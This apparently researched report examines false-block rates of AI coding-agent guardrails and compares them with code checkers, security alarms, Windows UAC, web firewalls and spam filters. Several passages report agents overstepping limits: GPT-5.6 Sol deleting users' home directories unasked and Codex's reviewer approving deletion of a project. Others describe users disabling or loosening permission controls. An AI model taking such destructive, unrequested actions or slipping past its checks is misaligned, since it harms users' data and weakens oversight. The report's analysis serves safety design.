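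Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. If the testers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 16%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved, and allowed 6 that testers refused. The comparison included no harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% figure therefore has to be read alongside auto mode's false block rate, for which the earlier estimates range from 0.4% to 19.8%.

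Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeated prompts wear people down, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless the researchers randomized when the command appeared, part of the decline could come from such differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose the timing or how many testers were in each group.

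Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 misses. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, so showing fewer prompts might not have helped much by itself.

The setting may have made testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the study to support the change to auto mode.

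Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

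But these users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents than auto mode sessions even if both methods worked equally well.

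### Whether false alarms cause the loosening

The data show that users approve nearly every prompt, that many have saved very broad permissions, and that most testers missed an obvious danger. Anthropic and OpenAI infer that frequent interruptions are a major reason for this behavior. Neither company has published data on whether a particular unnecessary prompt made a user more likely to loosen a control.

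*Stop asking me*, a programmer's account of using Claude Code, describes how repeated permission prompts led the programmer to loosen the tool's controls. During a software release, Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time to read some logs, although the programmer had already approved the command several times. The programmer first wrote more than 80 allow patterns and spent a week adjusting them, but the prompts continued. One project had accumulated 226 saved permissions. The programmer replaced them in five minutes with one rule that allowed every shell command and three that denied specific deletions.

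The keyword rules failed to recognise work that the programmer had already approved, so the programmer removed almost all of them. The programmer now thinks the original diagnosis may have been wrong because, according to current documentation, Claude Code checks each part of a combined command separately and can also prompt for approval of a change of directory. Whatever triggered the prompts, they were the reason the programmer added the blanket rule.

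Vorwerck reports similar complaints from companies. Garner Health's platform engineering manager describes maintaining lists of approved commands by hand and says the software rejected commands that combined several programs. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic selected these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so their accounts can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

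Users may also loosen controls for reasons other than false alarms. Someone who wants an agent to work overnight has to remove requests for approval, even justified ones, because nobody will be there to answer. People may also trust a newer model more, or accept a broad permission rule because the software suggests it. Each of these would produce the same usage figures even if there were no false alarms.

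An experiment could separate these causes. A company could randomly assign new users to one of two versions of a filter. Both would stop the same dangerous actions, but one would also have exceptions for most known false blocks. The company would compare the share of users in each group who disabled the filter or wrote a broad exception within 30 days. If the true shares were 25% and 20%, it would need about 1,100 users in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Where colleagues share settings, it should assign whole teams together, which would require more users.

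A difference between the groups would show that false blocks lead people to loosen the filter, but not whether people object to the mistakes or just to the number of interruptions. A third group could help separate the two if it received as many prompts as the group with the stricter version, but about actions that users want to check, such as sending an email to a customer. For safety, the company should test only rules against minor harms and keep backups and sandboxes in place for everyone.

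Existing logs could provide weaker evidence. If false alarms lead users to loosen their controls, users should be more likely to write an exception in the minutes after an unnecessary prompt than after a useful one, and the exception should usually cover the command that triggered the prompt. Researchers would still have to account for the type of work, since people may also want to run projects unattended when those projects produce many false alarms.

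### A Codex update withdrawn after four days

In July 2026, OpenAI itself withdrew a change to one of its approval controls. Codex has an optional mode, called Auto-review or Guardian, in which a second AI model decides whether the agent may act outside its sandbox. Version 0.144.0 of Codex came out on 9 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), and four days later version 0.144.2 restored the reviewer's previous policy. Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* quotes OpenAI's release note, which attributes the reversal to "a prompting regression", meaning that a change to the reviewer's instructions had made the reviewer work worse.

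Vaughan writes that the new instructions were meant to catch more dangerous actions, but the reviewer instead mistook ordinary uploads to private code repositories for data theft and flagged routine software publishing and the regular replacement of passwords and keys. The quoted release note mentions none of this, nor whether the reviewer had become too strict or too lenient. Vaughan also lists complaints from Codex's issue tracker, but they concern a separate classifier that screens conversations for signs of hacking, and some predate the July release.

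In *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name*, highlearningrate (2026) also confirms the rollback but cautions that it proves only that one change to the instructions was faulty. OpenAI clearly withdrew the update, but only Vaughan claims that it blocked routine work. The reviewer was an AI model, so the episode isn't evidence about keyword lists.

Codex also has a keyword guardrail, which OpenAI made stricter three days after the rollback. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.144.5 expanded a denylist of destructive commands to recognise more ways of writing a forced deletion, and gave clearer reasons for refusals. The release followed reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files without being asked. Vaughan gives no false block rate for the denylist before or after the change, so this account doesn't show how much legitimate work the new patterns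 stop.

### The dispute over running agents without prompts

Claude Code has a setting called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off permission prompts. Jim Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, argues in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* that careful people should use it. He describes approving a script, then a correction to the script, then another run. After a few harmless requests, the user stops reading them closely. The prompts then provide almost no protection, but the user still has to stay at the keyboard to answer them.

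Fisher's alternative is to limit the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems. Companies already do this with employees. They don't approve every script an employee writes, but a database or file service checks whether the employee's account is allowed to do what the script requests, and these checks don't become less reliable as requests add up.

Credentials can also separate actions that a rule based on a program's name would treat alike. *Stop asking me* gives the example of `gcloud`, a tool for managing Google's cloud services, which can both read logs and change infrastructure. A rule that allows every `gcloud` command permits both, but an account with read-only access could only read the logs.

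Fisher goes further and claims that turning off the prompts is safer because it forces people to set up proper access limits. That is the weakest step in the argument, because nothing forces them to. After reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this most commonly happened in full access mode without a sandbox or automated review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had tried to define a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. One user lost nearly every file on a Mac, according to Vaughan.

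A sandbox that prevented the agent from writing outside the project could have saved those local files, but limits on access to online services wouldn't have. The reports don't show how often such accidents happen, because Sottiaux mentions only "a handful" and doesn't say how many sessions ran in the same mode. An automated reviewer can also fail to prevent them. Vaughan also describes an April case in which Codex's reviewer approved the deletion of a whole project after the agent had wrongly decided that a rewrite was finished.

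The January 2026 forum essay *--dangerously-skip-permissions* argues against letting agents run unrestricted. It accepts that running Claude Code this way will probably be fine for now, but warns that people may keep the habit as agents become more capable and their mistakes more serious. It also questions whether users can weigh the benefits against the risks case by case, since time saved is much easier to see than an accident that hasn't happened yet. It recommends setting firm limits on possible damage first, then getting as much work done as possible within them.

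This is closer to Fisher's position than the titles suggest, because the essay doesn't defend reading every prompt. One commenter complains of about 100 requests an hour and admits to approving them without looking closely. Another turns the prompts off but runs the agent in a container that holds only what it needs. Similarly, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation for Codex recommends adjusting the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need review, for example by letting the agent write to a particular scratch directory.

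Both sides want limits that still work when nobody is paying attention, but they disagree about whether people who turn off permission prompts will set those limits first. A company could find out by counting how many sessions without these prompts run with restricted credentials or in a sandbox, but Anthropic's 25% figure doesn't separate protected sessions from unprotected ones.

### Protection after some users disable the filter

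A filter protects only the people who leave it on. If *d* is the share of dangerous actions it detects and *u* is the share of users who keep it on, then

protection = *d* × *u*

This is the share of all dangerous actions that the filter stops, assuming that every user faces the same number of them.

Suppose that a strict filter detects 95% of dangerous actions and causes 20 false blocks per user each month. A milder filter detects 70% and causes 5. After each false block, a user who still has the filter on switches it off with probability *q*, and nobody switches it back on. The share of users who keep it on after *k* false blocks is then (1 − *q*)^*k*. All these numbers are invented, but they give the following results after one month:

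| Chance of disabling after each false block | Strict filter: users keeping it | Strict filter: protection | Milder filter: users keeping it | Milder filter: protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 86% | 98% | 68% |
| 2% | 67% | 63% | 90% | 63% |
| 4% | 44% | 42% | 82% | 57% |

The strict filter protects more people if they rarely disable filters. At *q* = 2%, the two filters protect about the same number, and above that the milder filter protects more people and interrupts less work.

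Which filter is ahead can also change over time. At *q* = 0.5%, the strict filter is ahead after one month. After a year, each user would have had up to 240 false blocks with the strict filter and 60 with the milder one. About 30% of users would still have the strict filter on, giving 29% protection. With the milder filter, about 74% would still have it on, giving 52% protection. A short trial could therefore favour a filter that does worse in the long run.

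Nobody has published a value of *q* for a keyword guardrail. The randomised experiment described above could estimate it if the company also recorded how many false blocks each user had before disabling the filter. The value of *q* probably isn't constant, since a tenth false block in one afternoon may annoy a user more than the first.

The result could also change if false blocks are spread unevenly across users. They tend to cluster, so a few users may get most of them while everyone else keeps the filter on, which would improve the strict filter's result. But people who run agents all day would get more false blocks and probably more dangerous actions too. If they are the first to switch off the filter, it would stop a smaller share of dangerous actions than the table shows.

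The formula also treats all dangerous actions as equally bad. If the strict filter stops the deletion of a production database that the milder filter would miss, that may matter more than preventing all the minor accidents the milder filter stops. An operator could keep the rules against such harms where users can't switch them off, and let users disable the other rules one at a time.

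## How much error people accept from warnings, alarms and code checkers

Nobody has measured how many false blocks people will accept from a keyword guardrail, but older tools have interrupted skilled work for decades. Programmers use code checkers, which look for likely bugs without running the program, security staff watch alarms, and Windows users answer permission prompts. Many of these tools match fixed patterns, as keyword guardrails do, but most only warn, so people can ignore them and continue.

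### What programmers say they will tolerate

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (2016), Christakis and Bird invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. They asked developers for the highest false positive rate they would tolerate in a code checker, meaning the share of its warnings that are wrong (one minus precision). Nine in ten would accept a rate of 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%.

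Christakis and Bird advise designers of code checkers to aim for a false positive rate of no more than 15–20%. Their survey suggests a lower limit, since a 15% rate would already be too high for 53% of the developers, and a 20% rate for 76%. About half of the developers (50.7%) would accept more false positives to find more real bugs. They ranked false positives third among the things that make checkers hard to use, after unwanted checks that are on by default and badly worded warnings.

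False positives were a less prominent reason for giving up checkers. Only 9% of the developers, about 34 people, had used a checker and then stopped. Their main reasons were that the team no longer required it, that they had moved to a team without one, or that they couldn't find one that met their needs. Of all respondents, 46% used some way of suppressing warnings, which may help many of them tolerate a noisy checker.

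In the experience of developers at Coverity, a company that sells a bug finder, a false-positive rate above 30% easily causes problems. People start to ignore the tool, real bugs get lost among the false ones, and users then reject correct reports that they find hard to follow. A customer who sees about three false reports at the start may dismiss the whole tool. Coverity aims for a rate below 20% in its established checks. These figures come from years of sales and support work, not from a controlled study.

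The share of wrong warnings can also rise even if the checker doesn't change. Andy Chou, a co-founder of Coverity, pointed out in 2005 that programmers fix real bugs but tend to leave false positives in the code, as Reid (2020) recounts in *False positives over time*. If 20 of 100 warnings are wrong and programmers fix 60 of the 80 real bugs, half of the remaining 40 warnings are wrong. A keyword guardrail's share of wrong blocks could rise in the same way if developers respond to correct blocks by removing the danger, for example by taking away an agent's access to a production database, while harmless build commands still match the guardrail's keywords.

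### Google's measure of unhelpful warnings

Google uses a different definition of a false positive. *Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes a system that posts warnings as comments during code review. A warning is an "effective false positive" if the user chooses not to act on it. A correct warning therefore counts as a false positive if the programmer ignores it because they don't understand it or don't care. If the programmer makes the suggested change because it makes the code clearer, the warning isn't a false positive, even if it was wrong.

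The two definitions can give very different results. In May 2009, Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, an older checker, and fixed 640 of them (16%), according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). Many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix. By Google's measure, the 84% that weren't fixed were failures. That figure drops to at most 56% if filing a bug report counts as acting on a warning.

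Tricorder estimates the rate from the buttons that programmers click next to each warning:

not-useful rate = "not useful" clicks / ("not useful" + "please fix" + "apply fix" clicks)

When a check's rate reaches 10%, Google puts it on probation, and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, Google may turn it off. The rate across all checks settled at around 5% in 2014. Sadowski and colleagues write in the 2018 article that they first chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to suit developers. According to the earlier paper, Coverity uses the same limit, but Coverity's own developers give 20%, a figure Christakis and Bird also report.

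The clicks don't quite measure what the definition describes, because a programmer can ignore a warning without clicking anything. On an average day Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, and reviewers clicked "please fix" on 716 and "not useful" on 48. Most findings never appeared in a review because they concerned unchanged lines, and Google couldn't tell how many of the rest anyone had read. Many programmers also fixed problems without clicking. The true share of ignored warnings could be well above or below 5%.

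This measure is attractive for agent guardrails because it needs no labeller. An operator could count how often people approve a stopped action unchanged. But Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests, and if people treated stopped actions the same way, nearly every rule would seem to fail, including the useful ones. Hard blocks bias the measure in the other direction, because the agent has to change course whether the block was right or wrong. A false block followed by a long detour would look like a warning that somebody acted on.

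The person who overrides a block may also not be the one harmed by the mistake. An employee in a hurry might approve an email that contains patients' records, and an operator who dropped rules because of such approvals would remove protection from the patients. The count of overrides is more useful for finding rules that need a closer look. Sometimes the problem will be the message rather than the pattern. For one Tricorder check, 75% of the bug reports came from people who had misread the warning, and the check's author fixed them by rewording the warning or linking to an explanation.

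### Analysts who expect most alarms to be false

Security analysts work with far higher error rates than programmers say they would accept. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and 2 disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for one centre, where staff "still have to look at them". Other estimates varied widely, with one survey participant saying that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat and another saying 50 in 200. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, so the sample isn't random.

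Most of the 99% were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the rule detects what it was written to detect but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. For example, one rule reports every outdated version of Java, and many companies knowingly run outdated versions. A guardrail that blocks the deletion of a build directory makes the same kind of error.

Other alarms came from crude word matching. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off a database attack alarm because `DROP TABLE` is a database command that deletes data. The analysts felt they couldn't turn the rule off because they also relied on it to detect real attacks of that type.

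An earlier study that Alahmadi and colleagues cite found that analysts did not see false positives as a significant problem. Analysts may tolerate them because checking alarms is their job, but that reason doesn't apply to a programmer who wants to finish a release.

Staff may also dismiss alarms that indicate a real problem. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre alarms from their own workplace and asked which ones indicated a real problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. If staff misjudge about one alarm in six even when researchers are watching, the share of alarms they dismiss is only a rough guide to the share that are false.

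### Ignoring a prompt and turning it off

User Account Control, introduced in Windows Vista, asks for approval before a program makes a system-level change. In Microsoft data reported in Fathi's *User Account Control*, home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original version of Vista and 91% after its first major update. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt.

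Yet most people left User Account Control (UAC) on. Microsoft published *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) in reply to a magazine editor who had written that most users turned it off almost at once. In 9 million sessions, mostly from late 2007, UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. Fathi concedes that the setting was hard to find, so some of these users may have wanted to turn UAC off and failed.

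People who approve prompts by habit lose a moment each time but can still notice an unusual one, while people who turn the prompts off lose the protection and stop producing data about false alarms. A similar loss of data hid an error at Google, where a checker for C++ code was also running on files in another language, Objective-C. The Objective-C programmers had hidden all its results, and Sadowski and colleagues discovered the error only after Google stopped letting individuals filter results and the programmers began reporting bugs instead.

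Vista users approved a slightly larger share of prompts as prompts became less common, so seeing fewer of them did not visibly make users more selective. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, partly because software makers rewrote programs that had required administrator rights unnecessarily. Users may have been right to approve more often, if nearly all the remaining prompts were for changes they wanted.

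DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that people who saw more than two prompts in a session found them irritating and felt that they interfered with using the computer. A session lasted from switching the computer on to switching it off, or one day if that was shorter. The limit of two counts every prompt, including justified ones. In an agent session of 200 tool calls, two prompts would be 1% of calls.

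Microsoft derived the limit from a comparison of two groups testing Windows 7. One group saw prompts for all system-level changes, and the other saw them only when a program tried to make such a change. The first group saw more than two prompts in one of every 6.7 sessions, and the second in one of every 24. Malware infections did not differ meaningfully between the groups. But DeVaan doesn't say how many people took part, and infections may have been too rare for a small study to detect a difference.

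### When the tool stops the work itself

People probably accept fewer errors from a hard block than from a warning, because they can't ignore a block. Google allows code review comments to be unhelpful up to 10% of the time, but a check that stops the compiler must have essentially no effective false positives, because a false alarm would stop work on correct code. Before turning on such a check, the team runs it over Google's entire codebase and fixes every existing case. Google doesn't use compiler warnings, because programmers ignored them.

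Security staff who will read alarms that are nearly all wrong may similarly refuse to let the same tool act on them. In 2013, attackers put malware on the network of the retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Target's detection tool raised an alarm, and the staff who received it took no action. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the company's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is not unusual, since false alarms have left most security operations centres unwilling to let a tool automatically make decisions that could disrupt the business.

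The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of pattern-matching rules for web application firewalls, which check requests to a website and can block them before the site handles them. Of the tools in this section, it is the closest to a keyword guardrail. A new installation isn't tailored to the site it protects, so ordinary requests sometimes match a generic attack pattern.

CRS has four levels of strictness, called paranoia levels. Level 1 is the default, and each higher level adds rules and blocks more legitimate traffic. In a tutorial by the company netnea, *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, 10,000 test requests at level 4 set off more than 28,000 false alarms, because one request can match several rules. Operators deal with false alarms by writing exclusions, which disable a rule completely or only for certain addresses or form fields. According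 to OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*, this can take many weeks at level 4, and an operator who skips it may end up disabling the whole rule set.

The security company LevelBlue advises running any new firewall installation in detection-only mode first, the equivalent of log-only mode. OWASP CRS's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 Part 6 Tuning* (2026) recommends the same order for a major upgrade. The operator runs the new rules in detection mode, adds exclusions for legitimate requests, checks that the rules still catch known attacks, and only then starts blocking. The operator keeps detailed logging on for the first week afterwards.

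The other approach starts in blocking mode, but with a threshold so high that the firewall blocks almost nothing. Each matching rule adds points to a request's score, and the firewall blocks the request when the score reaches the threshold. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* recommends a threshold of 5 for incoming requests, but says that operators commonly start as high as 10,000 and lower the threshold as they remove false positives. An agent guardrail could do the same if its rules added up to a score. Most command denylists block on a single match, so their operators would have to move rules from log-only mode to blocking one at a time.

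### Why there is no common threshold

The limits look comparable until one asks what each is a share of:

| Tool | Level of error or interruption | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code checkers, Microsoft survey | 15–20% | Share of warnings that are wrong |
| Coverity | Aim below 20%, trouble above 30% | Share of reports that are wrong |
| Google, comments in code review | 10% | Share of clicks that reject the warning |
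| Google, errors that stop the compiler | Essentially zero | Errors that developers would not act on |
| Windows prompts | Two per session | All prompts, right or wrong |
| Security alarms | 99%, one analyst's estimate | Share of alarms that are wrong, including benign triggers |

None of these is a false block rate, because none is a share of legitimate actions. To convert a share of wrong blocks *w* into a false block rate *f*, an operator also needs the base rate *b* and the miss rate *m*:

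*f* = *b*(1 − *m*)*w* / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)]

Take the 15% that 47% of the Microsoft developers would accept, and a filter that catches 90% of dangerous calls:

| Dangerous calls per 100,000 | Dangerous calls caught | False blocks allowed | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.6 | 0.0016% |
| 100 | 90 | 16 | 0.016% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 159 | 0.16% |

Suppose 10 in 100,000 calls are dangerous and the developers' 15% limit applies to the share of blocks that are mistakes. The filter could then wrongly stop fewer than two legitimate calls, or about one in 63,000. The 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured for its model-based reviewer would be about 250 times too high. If the 15% instead applied to the share of legitimate calls that are blocked, the filter could wrongly stop about 15,000 of them, and 99.9% of its blocks would be mistakes.

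The three limits for code-checker warnings range from 10% to 30%, even though all are measured as shares of warnings. O'Callahan (2017) argues in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* that some groups of developers now accept high false-positive rates, at least in some domains, because a tool can be worth having if it finds bugs that people miss.

That fits the break-even rule. A filter with 44 false blocks per catch would fail every code-checker limit in the table, but it could still be worth running if each catch prevented enough harm and users left it on. The survey limits describe what people find annoying, so they are evidence about whether users would leave the filter on, not about what it is worth.

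An operator can still use Google's procedure of judging each check separately and giving its author a chance to fix it. Of the five airline gates that Reddy and colleagues tested, the 10% limit would put three on probation, and the 25% limit would remove only the baggage gate. However, the test tasks contained many attempts to break the policy, so the other two gates on probation could also exceed 25% in ordinary work.

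## Error rates in spam filtering

Email is the best-documented case of fixed word rules being applied to legitimate messages. Early spam filters relied on lists of words and patterns, much like today's keyword guardrails, and researchers have measured their errors since the 1990s. Email users label messages when they click "Report spam" or "Not spam", so filter developers get far more labelled examples than operators of agents do. Several studies report the share of legitimate mail that a filter wrongly removes and the share of spam that it misses, which correspond to a guardrail's false block rate and miss rate.

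### From single words to scores

In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) found that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of about 4,000 spam messages, with 1.2% false positives, presumably as a share of legitimate mail. Graham spent about six months writing rules that looked for individual features of spam. The last few percent of spam were very hard to recognise, and stricter rules stopped more legitimate mail.

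A rule can instead require several features at once. One pattern in Microsoft Outlook 2000 matched messages containing all of `,000`, `!!` and `$`, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000). Few legitimate messages contain all three, but "We got the $50,000 grant!!" does.

SpamAssassin, a free filter for mail servers, scores each message, much as the OWASP firewall rules score web requests. Many of its rules are regular expressions, and each match adds points. The default threshold for spam is 5.0, according to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*.

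Suppose a shop sends a customer an order confirmation on 4 January 2010. The date rule below is real, and the other two are invented:

| Rule that matches | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The year in the date is between 2010 and 2099 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| The message has no plain-text version | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| The subject line is in capitals | 0.9 | 5.2 |

The total is above 5.0, so SpamAssassin marks the confirmation as spam. The same message sent on 31 December 2009 would have scored 2.0 and reached the inbox.

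The date rule was meant to catch messages dated far in the future. The project's official warning, *NOTICE* (O'Shea, 2010), explained that the rule was adding up to 3.6 points to most mail dated 2010 or later. On Launchpad's *Y2K10 Rule Bug*, one user posted a legitimate message that had received 3.2 points from the rule. Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* dates the first report of the fault to November 2008 and the source code fix to June 2009, but the standard package for Debian, a version of Linux, still lacked it in January 2010. Romero (2010), in *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam*, suggested changing the pattern to match years from 2020 onwards, which would only have postponed the problem by ten years.

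The faulty rule could not mark a message as spam by itself, because its score of 3.6 was below the threshold of 5.0. A denylist with the same rule that blocks on a single match would have stopped nearly all new mail.

SpamAssassin's developers also recommend different thresholds depending on the consequences. In an older manual, they describe 5.0 as "quite aggressive" but suitable for a single user, and suggest 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. The order confirmation would have passed at 8.0. The developers advise against deleting marked messages automatically, but recommend a threshold of at least 15.0 for anyone who does. The default is still 5.0 in SpamAssassin 4.0.2.

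Graham objected that nobody knows what a score means, including the developer who sets it, and preferred to calculate a probability. Graham's filter counts how often each word appears in the user's own spam and legitimate mail, and uses the counts to give the word a spam probability. It then combines the 15 probabilities furthest from 50%:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)]

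In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 97%, while "describe" and "continuation" had 1% each. A message scored on these three words alone would get a probability of about 0.3%, far below Graham's 90% threshold for spam. In a plain keyword list, harmless words can't count in a message's favour.

### What a lost message costs

If a filter gives the probability *p* that a message is spam, its operator can calculate the blocking threshold from the relative harm of the two errors. Suppose that blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as delivering a spam message. Blocking the message then has an expected loss of λ(1 − *p*) and delivering it has an expected loss of *p*, so the filter should block it when *p* is greater than λ / (1 + λ).

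Androutsopoulos and colleagues chose λ according to what happens to a blocked message:

| What happens to blocked mail | Weight λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes it | 999 | 99.9% |
| The filter returns it and asks the sender to resend it to a private address | 9 | 90% |
| The same, but the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work | 1 | 50% |

The request to resend could include a simple question, such as "What is the capital of France?", to keep out automatic replies. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* also describes an even milder case, in which the filter flags suspected spam but leaves it in the mailbox.

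To compare filters, Androutsopoulos and colleagues divide the cost of having no filter by the cost of using one. If *S* is the number of spam messages, *L* the number of legitimate messages lost and *M* the number of spam messages missed, then

total cost ratio = *S* / (λ*L* + *M*)

A ratio above 1 means that the filter is better than none.

One study tested Outlook 2000's 58 keyword patterns, ignoring capitalisation, on 618 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages that its lead author had received. The reported percentages imply that the patterns blocked 13 legitimate messages (2.1%) and missed 226 spam messages (47%). If blocking a legitimate message counts the same as missing a spam message (a weight of 1), the total cost ratio is 481 / (13 + 226), or 2.01. At a weight of 9 the ratio falls to 1.40, and at 999 to 0.04, where the weighted errors are about 27 times as high as with no filter.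 The patterns stop being worthwhile at a weight of about 20, because they catch about 20 spam messages for each legitimate one they block. The break-even rule for guardrails uses the inverse of this ratio.

The 2.1% rate probably overstates how much of this person's mail the patterns would have blocked. The researchers kept only the first five messages from each sender, assuming that an address book would let later ones through. Dividing by all 1,182 saved messages instead gives 1.1%, so an allowlist of known senders would roughly halve the 2.1% rate.

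The better of two filters can also depend on the weight. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a learned filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results for two of its settings, with the counts worked out from the published percentages:

| | Eager setting | Cautious setting |
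|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages lost | 2 | 0 |
| Spam messages missed | 83 | 178 |
| Total cost ratio at λ = 1 | 5.66 | 2.70 |
| Total cost ratio at λ = 9 | 4.76 | 2.70 |
| Total cost ratio at λ = 999 | 0.23 | 2.70 |

The paper gives 2.86 for the cautious setting at a weight of 999, apparently because of rounding. The eager setting is better than the cautious one up to a weight of about 47 and worse than no filter above about 199.

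Only two messages cause this reversal. The cautious setting lost no legitimate messages, but that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.12%, or three messages in this collection. Three losses would reduce its ratio at 999 to 0.15. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter wasn't safe enough to delete messages automatically but was useful if the sender could resend a blocked message.

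### Developers' tests on their own mail

Androutsopoulos and colleagues took the weight of 999 from an earlier test at Stanford University and Microsoft. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues argued that yes-or-no rules were of limited use because they give no degree of confidence. Their learned filter blocked a message only if it calculated a probability of spam above 99.9%.

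In a test on 251 saved messages, a version of the filter that used only words lost about 5 of 76 legitimate messages and missed about 10 of 175 spam messages, judging by the published percentages. Sahami and colleagues then added about 35 hand-picked phrases and about 20 other features, such as the type of sender's address, the time of arrival and whether the message had an attachment. With these additions, the filter lost no legitimate messages and missed about three spam messages. But with only 76 legitimate messages in the test, the true loss rate could still be almost 4%.

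The saved mail also left out messages that people had read and deleted, so Sahami and colleagues tested a similar filter on everything one user received in a week. The filter lost 3 of 177 legitimate messages (1.7%) and missed 9 of 45 spam messages (20%). The 95% interval for the loss rate is about 0.4% to 5%. Two of the lost messages were news stories the user did not consider important. The third was a legitimate mention of spam, a forwarded advertisement that began "Check out this spam...".

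Graham's results were much better. The 2002 article reports no false positives and fewer than 5 missed messages per 1,000 spam messages. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) explains that the filter had been tested on about 4,000 legitimate messages, so zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.075%. The later count was 5 false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%. In the latest month reported, the filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages.

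One of the five lost messages was from someone in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals. Graham had recently made the filter distinguish capitals from small letters, which helped it recognise spam but made this message look like a common type of fraud. The earlier version would have let it through.

Graham did not trust the 0.06% figure, because the sample was small and it was sometimes unclear whether a message was spam. The count leaves out several of these ambiguous messages. In *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham also worries that his mail may be especially easy to filter, because a programmer's messages are full of technical words that rarely appear in advertisements.

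### An independent test of 53 filters

In 2005, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) tested 53 spam filters under the same conditions, using 318,482 messages (Cormack, 2006, *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*). Each filter received the messages one at a time in order of arrival and was given the correct answer after each decision. Few users give that much feedback, so filters may perform worse in daily use.

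Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes tests of spam filters on four collections of email. One combined published email from the energy company Enron with more recent spam, and developers ran their own filters on it. The other three were private mailboxes, whose owners ran the filters to protect privacy, so most developers never saw the mail.

The table compares SpamAssassin as shipped with the filter that ranked first overall, which learned from each user's mail with a method from data compression. It covers the three collections on which the organisers ran both:

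| Collection | Share that is spam | SpamAssassin: legitimate mail lost | SpamAssassin: spam missed | Learned filter: legitimate mail lost | Learned filter: spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 57% | 0.06% | 39.5% | 0.23% | 0.95% |
| "Mr. X" | 82% | 0.02% | 11.7% | 1.52% | 0.34% |
| "S. B." | 11% | 0.02% | 72.1% | 0.16% | 11.7% |

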